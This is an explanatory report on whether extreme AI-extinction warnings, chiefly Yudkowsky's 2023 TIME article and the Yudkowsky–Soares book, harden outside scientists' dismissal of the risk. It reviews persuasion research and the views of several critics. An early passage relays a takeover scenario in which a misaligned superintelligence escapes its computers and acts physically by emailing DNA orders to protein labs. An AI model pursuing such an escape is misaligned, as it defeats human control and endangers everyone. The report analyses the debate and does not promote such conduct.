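# Do Extreme Warnings of AI Doom Harden Scientists' Dismissal of the Risk?

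## What was said, and to which scientists?

For more than twenty years, a small group of writers and researchers has argued that artificial intelligence could end the human species. They mostly worry that people would lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. (A separate worry is that people would use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make a pathogen.) For most of that time, few scientists paid attention. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, journalists, government officials and researchers in unrelated fields began to hear the argument, and some of them probably heard it first in its starkest form.

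The best-known extreme warnings come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, who leads it. They hold that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and Yudkowsky has written that states should be ready to enforce a ban by bombing data centres. Critics say such statements led scientists outside machine learning to dismiss the whole subject, while defenders say they made it possible to discuss the risk at all. Part of the dispute is over versions of the proposal that Yudkowsky disowns.

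### The TIME article

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky explained why he had not signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing and wrote that he respected the signatories, but he thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asked for too little.

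The letter was about "human-competitive" AI, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that is smarter than people. He thought a laboratory might cross the relevant threshold without noticing. He argued that an AI made with present methods would probably not want what its makers want and would not care about living things. To it, people would be "made of atoms it can use for something else". He also argued that it would not stay inside its computers. Laboratories already produce proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, so the AI could act in the physical world by placing orders.

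Yudkowsky argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone who might have learned from it. He guessed that making such AI safe could take thirty years or more. He scorned OpenAI's plan to have a future AI do the safety research, and wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. He therefore predicted that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and said he meant this as the obvious outcome, not a remote chance.

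He asked for measures on the same scale. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for this training, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He said he might exempt systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban at all.

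Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence shows a country outside the treaty is building a GPU cluster, the allied states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should announce this beforehand, and their diplomats should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allies "are willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

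Within two days, on 30 March, he replied on Twitter to people who had accused him of calling for violence. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate of a law or treaty admits that people may die as a result. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and said he did not endorse shooting officials, even when they enforce bad laws.

On 31 March he clarified the nuclear passage. He wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign, and that he still thought the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons made sense. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear arms and threatened to retaliate. He conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that his plan would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor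 as a precedent. He did not expect any of it to happen, and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

In the article, the trigger for an airstrike is a country building "a GPU cluster", which the clarification narrows considerably to a data centre "that might kill everyone on Earth". A reader who had only the article would have had to infer the narrower target.

In an essay of 13 April 2026, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky again distinguished two kinds of violence. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded a reading of the essay, his practical argument is that only a global treaty on specialised AI hardware could work, and that attacks by private persons would not achieve even their own aims, because stopping one company, one researcher or one country's data centre would not change the overall course of AI development.

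### What the headlines kept

Many people learned of the proposal second-hand. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is the harshest of the short versions. Its text said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching" the technology, which he had not written. The headline is a crude but recognisable summary of his view, since he did rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. VICE also quoted the passage at length and objected, without relying on any misreading, that if China or the United States bombed a data centre on the other's soil, the result would be a war between nuclear powers.

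Futurism described Yudkowsky's remedy as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", which was its own wording, though it too printed the airstrike sentence. Business Insider led with "shut it all down". The short form was still circulating two and a half years later. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025, mentions as one of Yudkowsky's views that "we should bomb data centres" if rogue nations pursue superhuman AI in violation of international agreements. This version keeps the treaty but describes the target as a country violating it rather than one outside it.

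So a scientist who recoiled in 2023 may have been reacting to a nuclear threat that Yudkowsky never proposed, or to an airstrike that he did propose. He is less to blame in the first case. Still, anyone who mentions airstrikes and nuclear exchange in a magazine article can expect editors to put them in headlines, so it seems fair to count some of the distortion as a foreseeable result of the message.

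### The near-certain estimates

People who discuss these risks often state a P(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

Yudkowsky put the risk of AI doom at 99.5 per cent when the writer of his New York Times profile first met him, according to that profile. Soares put it at "at least 95%" in August 2025, according to the PanARMENIAN news agency's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which relays an interview in the London Times. Two months later, on New Zealand radio, he called it a good bet that a child born today is likelier to die from something AI does than to finish high school (RNZ, *Feature interview*, 2025). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer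 scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the highest number. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported it in April 2024 as 99.999999 per cent, which leaves humanity one chance in a hundred million, and Axios reported it in September 2026 as 99.99 per cent, which leaves one in ten thousand.

Others who take the danger seriously give much lower probabilities. Axios lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25 per cent for a catastrophic outcome, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20. The median answer among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5 per cent. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Even Yudkowsky partly agrees. Later in the same profile, he tells people who trade probabilities of doom to stop making up numbers.

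There is a further trap in comparing these figures, which is that some are conditional and some are not. Write S for the event that somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods, and D for extinction. If extinction by AI happens only by way of S, then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S).

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but who gives even odds that governments will prevent it from being built, has a P(doom) of about 50 per cent. The central claim in TIME is about the chance that everyone dies if superintelligence is built. Soares's 95 per cent is also conditional, since it holds "if current trends continue". Yudkowsky committed himself on the overall chance only with "I expect that we all die". A physicist who hears "99.5 per cent" cannot easily tell whether it is the conditional or the overall probability, and might reasonably find one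 much less absurd than the other.

### The book and the draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for a general audience. Their main claim is that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim to know how this would happen. The literary scholar Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that they tell a story of one AI's takeover and say that only its ending is a prediction.

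They again propose a worldwide ban on frontier AI research and accept war against a nuclear-armed state as a last resort, "because data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". They are more exact about computing power than Yudkowsky was in 2023. According to Collier's *More Was Possible*, their rule is that no one may privately hold more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when frontier training runs used tens of thousands.

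In November 2025 MIRI's policy team turned the idea into a draft treaty between the United States and China, which other countries could join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's limits on training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Runs above 10²² would need monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. GPT-4, already an old model, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the proposed limit. Owners of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" would have to move them into monitored facilities. The H100 is a specialised AI chip, and 16 of them cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025. Signatories would also restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer.

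Article XII puts the airstrike proposal in legal language. Given credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence, signatories could use sanctions, asset restrictions and appeals to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after exhausting those measures, they could take targeted cyber or military action. They would have to limit collateral harm, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the activity ended.

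### Confidence, severity and tone

In this report, a warning is an extreme framing if it states near-certain extinction, asks for drastic measures such as military enforcement, or does both. Mentioning extinction is not enough, and a statement of 30 May 2023 mentions it but does neither. Its full text reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble described severe risks as difficult to voice and presented the statement as a way to open up discussion.

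The statement and the TIME article are about the same subject but differ in three ways, which are worth separating because a listener could object to any one of them and accept the others.

- **Confidence** is how sure the speaker claims to be. The signatories of May 2023 gave no probability. Yudkowsky called death the obvious outcome.
- **Severity** is how drastic the requested measures are. "A global priority" commits a government to almost nothing, while the TIME proposal commits it to a possible war.
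- **Tone** is the manner of delivery. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a child's lost tooth, and grief that the girl might not grow up. MIRI's treaty summary permits military strikes too, but in the style of an arms-control document, with precedents from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and START I, and its opening line says only that catastrophe is "the most likely outcome".

Confidence and severity are hard to separate in practice, though they are less closely tied than Yudkowsky's reasoning suggests. He thought policymakers would grant so large a request only if they believed that their own children would otherwise die. But somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent might still want a treaty backed by force, and Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999 per cent does not by itself imply any particular policy. Authors can change their tone without giving up any part of their position.

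### Outside scientists

The dispute is over how outside scientists react, meaning working scientists whose field is not machine learning, such as physicists, biologists, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The definition depends on what a person works on, so Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics does not make him an outside scientist. AI researchers are a separate group. They know the systems at first hand and many have a career at stake, so their opinions may change for other reasons. TIME and the book mainly addressed a third group, the general public. None of these texts was aimed at outside scientists in particular.

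Their opinion still matters. Journalists and governments go to them for a scientific judgement from someone with no stake in the AI industry, and a dismissive physicist can do much to make a subject look unserious. They are also competent to judge parts of the argument. Whether an AI could get from emailed DNA sequences to a weapon is largely a question for biologists, and physicists have long experience verifying nuclear treaties, on which MIRI modelled its draft treaty. The measures would also affect their work. MIRI notes that its limit of 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. The draft permits AI for narrow purposes such as scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, but a chemistry department with a cluster above the limit would have to move it to a monitored site.

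Some scientists outside AI were worried early. The Center for AI Safety counted physicists, climate scientists, nuclear scientists and pandemic scientists among the people who signed its statement in May 2023, two months after the TIME article. The article had therefore not put everyone off, but the signatures don't measure how many others it did put off, and these scientists signed a mildly worded statement.

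A few scientists have since heard the stark version of the warning in person. In February 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) invited Soares to the University of Texas at Austin to talk about the book and take questions, and told his readers to expect an extremely lively session. Nobody seems to have counted how many scientists outside the field have read Yudkowsky or Soares at length, and how many have heard only that someone wanted to bomb data centres.

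## What would count as a backfire, and when does psychology predict one?

Suppose a biologist thought in February 2023 that AI had a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity, and a month later she read the TIME article. Saying that the article backfired on her could mean any of five things.

- She moves away from the message, and now puts the chance at 2 per cent.
- She does not move. She thought 5 per cent before and thinks 5 per cent after.
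- She gives an old dismissal a new excuse. She used to wave the subject away as science fiction, and now waves it away because its advocates want to bomb data centres.
- She thinks less of Yudkowsky, but no less of the argument. She may even have gone up to 6 per cent while deciding that he is a crank.
- She extends her low opinion of Yudkowsky to his moderate colleagues. When a cautious computer scientist down the corridor raises the subject, she thinks of airstrikes and changes the topic.

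Strictly, a message backfires when it causes someone's attitude to move away from the position it promotes. Only the drop to 2 per cent fits that definition, but it is not necessarily the worst of the five. A biologist who will no longer listen to anybody on the subject is probably a greater loss to the cause than one who has lowered a guess by three points. Even a new excuse can do harm if it outlasts the old one. The complaint about airstrikes could do so, because better AI systems weaken only the complaint about science fiction.

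### What a hostile quotation leaves open

Suppose that in 2024 she tells a reporter, "The people who worry about this want to bomb data centres." That remark is compatible with everything on the list. The effect of the article on her is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is her estimate in 2024 after reading the article and Y₀ is the estimate she would have held in 2024 if she had never seen it. A backfire is a negative effect. The quotation gives at best a rough idea of Y₁. Knowing her estimate from February 2023 would help, but it is not Y₀, because a great deal else happened in between.

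The difference can change whether a warning counts as a backfire. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the TIME article. If GPT-4 alone would have raised her estimate to 15 per cent but it stayed at 5 per cent, the article backfired by ten points. If chatbots' blunders alone would have lowered her estimate to 1 per cent but it fell only to 2 per cent, Yudkowsky had a small success.

Her own explanation can't settle the matter either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had little to do with what had influenced them. The scientists who supply quotations are also not a representative sample, since someone who read the article and was unmoved has no reason to write about it.

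Researchers deal with this by assigning messages at random and estimating the average Y₀ from the people who did not get the message. They still have to choose what the comparison group reads. If the stark article takes readers from 5 to 8 per cent and a mild one would have taken them to 12, the stark article has not backfired, but a campaigner who could have published either made a mistake by choosing the stark one. Much of the argument about Yudkowsky is about this comparison between stark and mild articles. His defenders can answer that a mild article would have had fewer readers, but experiments that assign people what to read cannot test that.

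### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The idea that people harden their views when contradicted owes much of its fame to *When Corrections Fail*, a 2010 study by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. They gave American undergraduates mock news stories containing a misleading political claim, and some of the stories included a factual correction. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction were more likely to believe that it had them than conservatives who read no correction. Similarly, about two thirds of conservatives who read that President Bush's tax cuts had not raised government revenue agreed with the false claim that they had, compared with about a third of those who read no correction. The samples were small, and the weapons result mostly did not replicate in their second experiment.

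Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then tried to produce the effect. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested 52 issues, choosing partisan ones where backfire should be most likely. They found no correction that caused it. People generally moved towards the facts, including facts that embarrassed their own side.

Nyhan came to agree, writing in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021) that journalists and other researchers had exaggerated how general the original finding was. He now thinks corrections usually work a little, but their effect fades or politicians and media figures drown them out by repeating the false claim.

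These findings concern how students and the American public respond to corrections of fact. A forecast of extinction is not a correction, so a physicist could still respond to one by dismissing the risk more firmly. But the best-known reason to expect that response routinely no longer holds. If Nyhan's later account applies to scientists, repeated messages about AI risk from their most respected colleagues should influence them more than one article in TIME.

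The older social judgment theory does predict that people will recoil from extreme positions in particular. Scileppi (1973) summarises the theory in *The Effects of Source Credibility and Ego Involvement on Attitude Change*. Sherif and Hovland held that each person has a range of positions they can accept and a range they reject. A message in the rejected range seems further from the person's own view than it is, and if it changes their mind at all, it pushes them further from the position it argues for. The more closely someone's identity is tied to the issue, the wider their rejected range. The theory therefore predicts that AI researchers will recoil more readily than scientists outside the field, since most outsiders' identities have little to do with the future of AI.

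Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested the prediction directly on Dutch students in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In their first study, 89 students gave opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, saw one other person's opinion, and answered again, 617 times in all. The further away the other opinion was, the further they moved towards it. On the fitted curve, a student 60 points away moved about 13 points closer. The movements away came mainly from students who had almost agreed with the other person.

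The second study also tried to make students dislike their partners. Students learned, for instance, that their partner had cheated them in a game or sent them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, about 34 per cent moved towards it, 58 per cent stayed put and 8 per cent moved away, and the shares were nearly the same whether or not the experimenters had tried to create dislike. That part of the test was weak, because the average rating of the partner fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100. Takács and colleagues also deliberately kept credibility and group loyalties out of the experiment, and both matter when a physicist reads Yudkowsky. Still, *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that experimenters have found no reliable tendency for distance or dislike to push people away from a source.

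In the Groningen studies, students liked a partner less the further apart their opinions were. In the second study, they rated very distant partners below neutral, yet on average they still moved towards those partners' opinions. So the biologist could come away thinking less of Yudkowsky but rating the risk slightly higher, and an observer who hears only her opinion of him would mistake this for a backfire.

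### Credentials and distance

The research that bears most closely on extreme framing is about two quantities. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience takes the speaker to be. Discrepancy is the distance between what a message claims and what its audience already believes. If m is the position in the message and a is the listener's own, then discrepancy is

D = m − a.

The simplest view is that people move a fixed fraction of D, the distance between their own position and the message's, so the most extreme claim always moves them furthest. By the late 1950s, experimenters had found both this pattern and a contrary one, in which a moderately distant message moved people furthest.

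Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, thought that credibility would explain the disagreement. They started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when a source they respect disagrees with them. Someone reading a printed message cannot change the author's mind, so she can relieve the discomfort only by changing her own or by dismissing the author. She cannot dismiss a perfectly credible author, so such an author should be more persuasive the more extreme his claims are. An author with no credibility causes no discomfort and changes no minds. An author in between becomes easier to dismiss as his claims get more extreme, so his influence should rise and then fall.

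In one experiment, students rated stanzas of obscure poetry and then read a more favourable opinion of a stanza they had disliked, attributed to either T. S. Eliot or a student at a teachers' college. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reports that the results were much as predicted. Eliot, the highly credible source, had more influence when the opinion was moderately far from the reader's own than when it was close, and did not lose significant influence when it was very far. The teachers' college student, the moderately credible source, had the most influence at moderate distances.

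In *Communicator Discrepancy, Source Credibility, and Opinion Change*, Bochner and Insko (1966) had students read an essay on how much sleep people need each night. The essay recommended anything from eight hours, which is about what most people already believe, down to none. Some students believed the author was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, others that he ran a local YMCA. The YMCA director changed students' opinions most when he recommended three hours, and the laureate when he recommended one. Even the laureate was less persuasive when he recommended no sleep, though Nemecek notes that this drop was not statistically significant.

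The sleep experiment allows a rough derivation for AI. Let x be the distance of a claim as a share of the greatest distance possible, and p the value of x at which a speaker is most persuasive. A simple curve that rises to a peak at p and then falls is

persuasion = x(1 − x/2p).

The sleep data put p at 5/8 for the YMCA director and 7/8 for the laureate. If the listener starts at a 5 per cent chance of extinction, a claim of 99.5 per cent has an x of 94.5/95, or almost 1. In arbitrary units, the curve gives:

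| Probability of extinction claimed | Speaker with modest credentials | Nobel laureate |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 29 | 35 |
| 99.5% | 20 | 43 |

The shape of the curve and the conversion from hours of sleep to percentage points are both assumptions, so only the ordering deserves attention. The speaker with modest credentials loses about a third of his influence by claiming 99.5 per cent instead of 50, while the laureate gains influence. At 15 per cent, the speaker's credentials hardly matter. Hinton, who has the Nobel Prize, gives 10 to 20 per cent, while Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, gives a number so high that a speaker needs strong credentials to avoid losing influence.

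The bottom row doesn't support the critics either. Even past his peak, the speaker with modest credentials moves people further with an estimate of 99.5 per cent than with 15. The falling curve means that he persuades people less, but they still move toward his view. Aronson and colleagues' theory predicts no movement only if scientists give Yudkowsky no credibility at all, and even that would not be a backfire.

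A physicist may also measure the distance between two estimates in odds rather than percentage points. Going from 99.5 per cent to Yampolskiy's 99.999999 per cent adds half a percentage point, but it raises the odds from about 200 to one to a hundred million to one. Someone who thinks in odds would see the second estimate as far more extreme, and should find it easier to conclude that its author is not serious.

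Expectations matter as well. Nemecek separates discrepancy from what he calls disconfirmation, the distance between the message and the message the audience expected from that speaker:

D* = m − mₑ.

Nemecek describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a convicted mobster and a prosecutor each argued for or against giving the authorities more power. Each was more persuasive when he argued against his own interest, and when both argued for more power, the mobster was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. Nemecek suspected that disconfirmation (D*) was the real cause of the effects that others had credited to discrepancy (D). He tested this on 183 students at a small college and found that he was wrong, because discrepancy still had an effect when he held disconfirmation constant.

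So a speaker can be more persuasive by taking a position people don't expect. Yudkowsky has been warning about AI for more than twenty years, so another warning from him surprises nobody. Warnings from Hinton are more surprising because he helped invent the technology, which makes him more like the mobster who asks for more police. The heads of AI companies are harder to classify because a listener can take their warnings either as admissions against their own interest or as advertisements for a powerful product.

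All of this is tentative. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a modelling paper, treats the rise and fall as the established pattern and cites several experiments for it, but Takács and colleagues found something close to a straight line. So did Cohen (1971), in *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm*. Cohen's subjects moved a constant fraction of the distance whatever they thought of the source. Scileppi expected his 190 students to change less after reading a less credible source, but could not confirm it. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that credibility has a moderate effect, 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations straight after the message, and that the effect depends on how much people already know and how firmly they hold their view.

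The subjects in the individual experiments were mostly students judging poems, bedtimes or invented characters, and none of these experiments tested working scientists on a scientific claim. It is unclear how scientists would differ. They have more practice in judging an argument apart from its author, but they also have far more to read than they can manage. Credentials are a quick filter, particularly for physicists and mathematicians, who get letters from self-taught authors claiming world-changing results. Scileppi found that students who could voice their reactions to the message changed their minds less than students who only read it. This finding may apply to scientists better than the others do, because voicing objections is a large part of their work.

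### Fear and death

An extinction warning is also a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a danger. Early findings on fear appeals conflicted. Sigall and Helmreich recount in *Opinion Change as a Function of Stress and Communicator Credibility* that Janis and Feshbach found in 1953 that persuasion rose with fear up to a moderate level and then fell, while Leventhal and his associates generally found no such fall. Sigall and Helmreich themselves found that a communicator's credibility made a difference to calm people but not to highly stressed ones. But the fear in their experiment had nothing to do with the message, according to Scileppi, so the result is weak evidence that credentials stop mattering when the message itself frightens the reader.

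*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. It found that fear appeals worked on average, by about 0.29 standard deviations, and identified no circumstances in which they backfired. Appeals that also told people what they could do about the danger worked about twice as well as those that did not. The TIME article looks weak on this point because it asks governments for a worldwide ban but offers readers nothing comparable to do, and its author wrote two days later that he expects everyone to die. On this evidence, the article should still have had some effect, but perhaps only half as much as if it had told readers what they could do.

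Most of those samples came from health research, where the audience already accepts that smoking or unprotected sex is dangerous and the question is whether they will act. By contrast, outside scientists often doubt that the danger from AI exists. A fear appeal is probably much less effective on them, but the meta-analysis can't be used to estimate how much less.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a group of campaigners and researchers, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are the wrong way to reach people. They give three reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so fast AI progress feels unreal to them. And they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues say readers are likely to dismiss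 the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

Their own test was a survey of 1,063 American adults in October 2025. It used 18 short messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs and children ranked highest overall and existential risk ranked last, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

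This ranking is useful for planning a petition, but it is poor evidence of a backfire, because some message has to come last and that message may still persuade. The survey did not measure beliefs before or after people saw the messages, and it had no control group that saw none. The argument from fear of death is also weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) had many laboratories repeat a classic experiment on how reminders of death make people defend their worldview, and could not reproduce the effect. Finally, the respondents were members of the public who were mainly asked what would move them to act, whereas an outside scientist's dismissal usually concerns whether the claim is true.

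### The price of certainty

The most conspicuous feature of the extreme framing is how sure the speaker sounds. Most people who know nothing else about a speaker take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but they change their minds about him when he turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge witnesses in a trial. A confident witness was more believable until an error came to light. After that, a witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail could be more believable than one who had been sure of it.

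In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and another group of colleagues had participants judge possible advisers and collaborators. Overconfidence again helped at first. Once participants saw how the advisers had performed, they marked down those who had expressed their confidence in words, but not those who had only looked confident. Giving a probability of 99.5 per cent is a very explicit way of expressing confidence in words.

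In both cases the penalty came after the listeners had learned the truth. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. If it is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it, and it can be proved wrong only if somebody builds superintelligence and people survive. Taken literally, these experiments imply that Yudkowsky's near-certainty helps him for now.

That seems too generous for scientists. The people in these experiments were ordinary adults or students with no independent knowledge of the subject, whereas a physicist used to reporting error bars may regard an estimate of 99.5 per cent as a mistake in itself, whatever happens later. No one appears to have tested this on scientists outside AI. The closest experiment gave AI researchers stark and mild material to read. Scientists may also catch errors in the parts of the case that fall in their own field. If a biologist thinks Yudkowsky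 is wrong about the emailed DNA sequences, the witness experiments suggest that Yudkowsky will lose more credibility than someone who had called that route a possibility.

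## What did dismissive scientists object to?

Few scientists outside machine learning have explained in print why they dismiss the risk of extinction from AI, and those who have done so hardly mention airstrikes. They object to the idea that AI could kill everyone, to the people who promote it and to the attention it gets. This is only weak evidence against the claim that Yudkowsky's wording caused their dismissal, because a physicist who disliked only the airstrikes would have little reason to write an essay against the whole subject.

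We can better judge whether the extreme framing influenced a critic if we know which part of it they attacked, whether they had already made up their mind, and whether they also reject mild warnings.

### Becker, Osborne, Myers and Ball

Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic in 2025. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he argued that people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf writes that he and Becker were also annoyed that the book never clearly defined intelligence, and that its blustering style reminded Becker of a precocious teenager who had never outgrown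 his worst habits.

That last complaint is about tone, and it makes Becker the clearest case of a physicist irritated by how the warning was delivered. But he had rejected Yudkowsky's ideas before he read the book. His own *More Everything Forever* came out months earlier, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that it opens with Yudkowsky, particularly his hopes for perfect health and immortality. Becker rejects a whole picture of the future in which both paradise and doom depend on superintelligence. He might have responded more politely if Yudkowsky and Soares had written more politely, but he would presumably still have disagreed.

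It is harder to say whether Becker's view predates the extreme framing. The TIME article appeared two years before his book, and Yudkowsky had publicly expressed hopelessness even earlier. In a post on 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Becker may have formed his opinion partly in response to statements like these.

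Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics in Hannover, fits the definition of an outside scientist better than Becker does. In an essay that Business Insider reported on, he called the idea of a runaway intelligence explosion "a religious eschatology dressed up in scientific language". He attacked AI companies for presenting themselves as guardians against catastrophe, which he thinks lets them escape the ordinary liability of firms that sell products. His complaint applies at least as much to a cautious warning from Amodei as to one from Yudkowsky.

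Osborne, a physicist, also argued that scenarios of runaway AI fail once one considers physical limits such as energy use and thermodynamics. Physics does limit any such process, but the limit seems to be well above human intelligence. A human brain needs only about 20 watts for human-level thinking, and a data centre that draws 100 megawatts has five million times as much power. To rule out superintelligence, Osborne would need to show that more power and hardware cannot produce more intelligence, but that is a question about algorithms, on which a physicist has no special authority.

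In *It's going to get ugly on the AI front*, the biologist PZ Myers (2026) called anyone who cites Yudkowsky "a victim of extreme derangement". His reason was that AI is not intelligent and is only a tool that bad people can use to do bad things. He did not mention airstrikes or probabilities. Myers has mocked Silicon Valley's forecasts since at least 2010, when he attacked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions about reverse-engineering the brain, so Yudkowsky was probably a new target for an opinion he already held. His view that AI has no intelligence also looks harder to sustain than his contempt for Yudkowsky, because every improvement in AI weakens it.

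Philip Ball, a science writer with a doctorate in physics, objected to a much lower estimate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) thought both men were sincere but wrote that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". He was also unimpressed by Hinton's Nobel Prize, remarking that Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that leave cognitive scientists in despair.

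Students in the sleep experiment gave a Nobel laureate more leeway than a YMCA director, but in that remark Ball gives Hinton credit for his prize-winning work and very little else. If many scientists reason like this, strong credentials do less to protect an alarming claim from dismissal than the experiment implies, at least when the claim falls outside the speaker's own work.

A month later, Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument concerns the framing of the debate, not the numbers. He meant the assumption that people who build AI must know best what it will do. He was provoked by a 10 per cent estimate from company staff, and mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares only as having issued the same warning earlier. A lower number or a gentler tone would therefore probably not have satisfied him.

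Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies and is closer to the field than the others, rejects the extreme claim without dismissing the subject. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) called the book's explanation of how AI would exterminate humanity weak and unconvincing. He objected that a motive and superior intelligence would not be enough to kill every person, and that the people who predict this know nothing about how wars work. Yet he praised the book as a call to take AI risk seriously, and he had signed the open letter of March 2023. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says he fully shares the doomers' desire to prepare for the future. Critics of Yudkowsky fear that scientists who think poorly of the argument for certain doom will also dismiss more moderate warnings, but Marcus has not done so.

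### Nature and the one-sentence statement

The most prominent dismissal in a scientific publication was a Nature editorial, *It's time to talk about the known risks of AI*, published on 29 June 2023. It said that talk of extinction, like a magician's sleight of hand, draws attention away from the harm AI already does. It ended by saying, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

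They also listed the events that had prompted them to write: the open letter of March, Hinton's resignation from Google, the one-sentence statement of May, and the British government's announcement on 7 June that it would host a summit on AI safety. They did not mention the TIME article or airstrikes, or discuss probabilities. All these events could have happened without the TIME article, and the editors would then have had the same reasons to write.

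So critics of Yudkowsky cannot cite this editorial as an example of the damage they say he did. They could still argue that the TIME article had already made extinction sound like a crank's subject, and that this influenced how the editors read the milder statement. Nothing in the editorial supports this, though editors don't always name everything that has influenced them.

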